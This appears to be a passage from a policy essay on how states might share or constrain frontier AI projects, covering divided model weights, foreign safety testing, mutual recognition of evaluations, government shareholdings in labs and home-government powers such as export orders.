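| Model weights | Encrypted and divided among the founders, and readable only if six agree |

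The shutdown switches and divided weights are meant to stop the United States from seizing the project once it had built AGI. No other design here tries to replace trust with technical controls. But members would also ban frontier training outside the project, and the original Intelsat is a warning about such restrictions. The Soviet Union stayed out and founded its own organization, Intersputnik, in 1971. Intelsat members also had to avoid launching satellites that would seriously hurt its business. When France and Germany built a satellite called Symphonie, the United States would launch it only for experimental use. That condition helped persuade Europeans to build their own rocket, Ariane.

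Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests giving countries outside the coalition major benefits and credible assurances that the coalition will not violate their sovereignty. Rivals would want to know who could enforce those assurances once the coalition had the only AGI.

Smaller joint projects would not threaten any partner's independence. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) advises mid-sized countries to pool specialized data and the early stages of training, and to bet on research that does not require matching American spending. An opinion article in the Taipei Times (2025) goes further and proposes an "Airbus for AI" that would give its models away. A model that anyone can download would be far less useful as a political weapon, but harder to withdraw if it proved dangerous. The European Future AI Lab is the closest existing example.

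In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes spreading ownership through the stock market. Foreign governments, including rivals, could each buy perhaps 20% of an American lab, and the US government would promise not to nationalize it, tax it punitively or force foreign shareholders to sell. He argues that a US national project would exclude 95.8% of the world's people, and that owning shares would give rivals profits and some votes, which would slightly reduce their incentive to race.

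Bostrom admits that China would probably continue its own projects anyway. The June order is another reason for doubt. Qatar's wealth fund had invested in Anthropic in 2025, but Qatari users still lost access to Fable along with everyone else, since foreign shareholders get a share of the profits but cannot overrule an export order.

### Opening a lab to foreign testers

A government could also attach a condition to loan guarantees and cheap computing. A lab that accepted either would have to give foreign safety institutes each new model at the same time as the home institute, or lose the support.

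Public funders have required openness before. In 1996 the agencies and charities behind the Human Genome Project agreed that their laboratories should publish new stretches of DNA sequence within a day. Laboratories in six countries, including China, worked together on that basis. But publishing DNA sequences was much less dangerous than sharing a hacking model would be, and the laboratories had no product to protect. No government appears to have made its AI funding conditional on foreign testing. American chip grants instead came with limits on what recipients could build in China.

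The condition would also have little influence on the richest labs. For a lab with $30 billion in annual sales, a guarantee that saved $200 million a year would be worth about two and a half days of sales. It would matter much more to Cohere or Mistral, but their governments already want common rules. And if OpenAI gave its shares away, Washington would have no payment to withhold.

The government that wrote the condition could also waive it. In September 2026 the White House asked labs to withhold models from Britain, and a clause in an American contract would have helped the British only if they could enforce it themselves. A treaty, or a contract that named the foreign institutes as parties, would be stronger.

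Governments could also agree to recognize one another's AI evaluations. About thirty countries already do this for the security of software and computer equipment, under an arrangement called Common Criteria. A laboratory in one member country tests a firewall, and the others accept the certificate. Since 2014, however, members have generally had to accept certificates only up to a fairly basic level of scrutiny. Governments still rely on their own experts or a few close partners for products that protect their most sensitive secrets. They would probably treat AI evaluations the same way, accepting routine tests but insisting on repeating those for dangerous hacking or biology skills.

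Recognition also takes time. The United States and the EU agreed in 1998 to rely on each other's inspections of drug factories, but American officials wanted to examine each European agency first and did not finish until 2019. The British and Canadian institutes' aim to recognize each other's security practices is more realistic because only two institutes have to agree.

### A 5% stake in two versions

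Suppose the US government owns 5% of OpenAI. In one version, an independent manager holds non-voting shares and no official sits on the board. In the other, a Commerce Department official is a director, and the government can veto a sale of the company, a move abroad or the release of a model. The two holdings would be about equally easy to challenge as subsidies, since that depends on what the government paid, but they differ in what outsiders could check.

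| Who is checking | Passive holding | Board seat and veto |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A European regulator | The fund's rules, the terms of the shares and the list of directors | The same documents, which would show the veto |
| A German hospital buying the service | Where its data goes, what the contract promises and how the model performs | The same, and whether the veto could affect its service |
| The British AISI | Whether it received the model when CAISI did, and whether the two sets of scores agree | The same, but not whether the lab or the government caused a delay |

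The European regulator would notice the biggest difference. It could confirm from public documents that a passive holder had no formal power, whereas a veto over releases might amount to "decisive influence" under the EU's draft cybersecurity law. It could demand the lab's board minutes, but it could not listen to calls between the lab and the White House in either case.

The hospital would learn little from the shareholding. It mainly fears losing the service, and a contract could promise compensation but could not keep the model running if an American order required a shutdown. A sensible buyer would keep a second supplier in both cases.

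If AISI got access to a model three weeks late, it could also suspect a government director of causing the delay. The director would see unreleased results and sales plans too, and foreign officials might expect these to reach other parts of the government. American company law requires directors to act for the company and all its shareholders, but outsiders would seldom learn of a breach.

Removing the votes from a stake would not remove the state's financial motive, since the stake would be worth the same. Tech Policy Press warns that even a stake of 1% to 5% could become "political insurance" for a company and encourage opaque bargains with the state. Disclosing every contact between the fund, the lab and the testing agency would help more than removing votes alone.

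One advantage of the veto is that Washington could promise allies to block any release until their institutes had finished testing, and could keep that promise. A passive shareholder could not. Although passive ownership worries foreigners least, it would therefore also do the least for cooperation. A law requiring joint testing would bind every American lab without the government having to own any of them.

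### Orders from the home government

These designs limit what a government can do as an owner, but a government has other powers over companies on its territory. Bostrom points to Lockheed Martin, the largest American weapons maker, in which the US government ordinarily holds no shares. The government is its main customer, licenses its exports, places staff in its factories and can use the Defense Production Act to make it put urgent government orders first. According to jhallard's blog essay *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, the Pentagon threatened in February 2026 to use that act to change Anthropic's terms of service. It is unclear whether the act would have allowed this, but the government had no stake in Anthropic when the Pentagon made the threat.

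China's 2017 intelligence law requires citizens and organizations, whether state-owned or private, to support state intelligence work. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that any country relying on American or Chinese AI companies is exposed to decisions made in Washington or Beijing. It advises mid-sized countries to build enough capacity of their own to keep a choice, without trying to become self-sufficient.

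A host government can promise not to use its powers. Bostrom suggests writing such promises into laws and treaties, and placing some data centres abroad, where other governments could seize them if the United States broke its word. These measures would give the United States more to lose by issuing an order. But Congress can repeal a law, and the United States has left treaties before, including the 1987 ban on medium-range missiles, which it quit in 2019. American export rules would still cover American chips and models in a foreign data centre.

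Forethought's proposal for divided weights and shutdown switches gives other countries the most assurance, because they could stop Washington from running the shared model alone instead of relying on an American promise. But half of the data centres, and probably most of the engineers, would still be in the United States, so a determined US government could start training another model.
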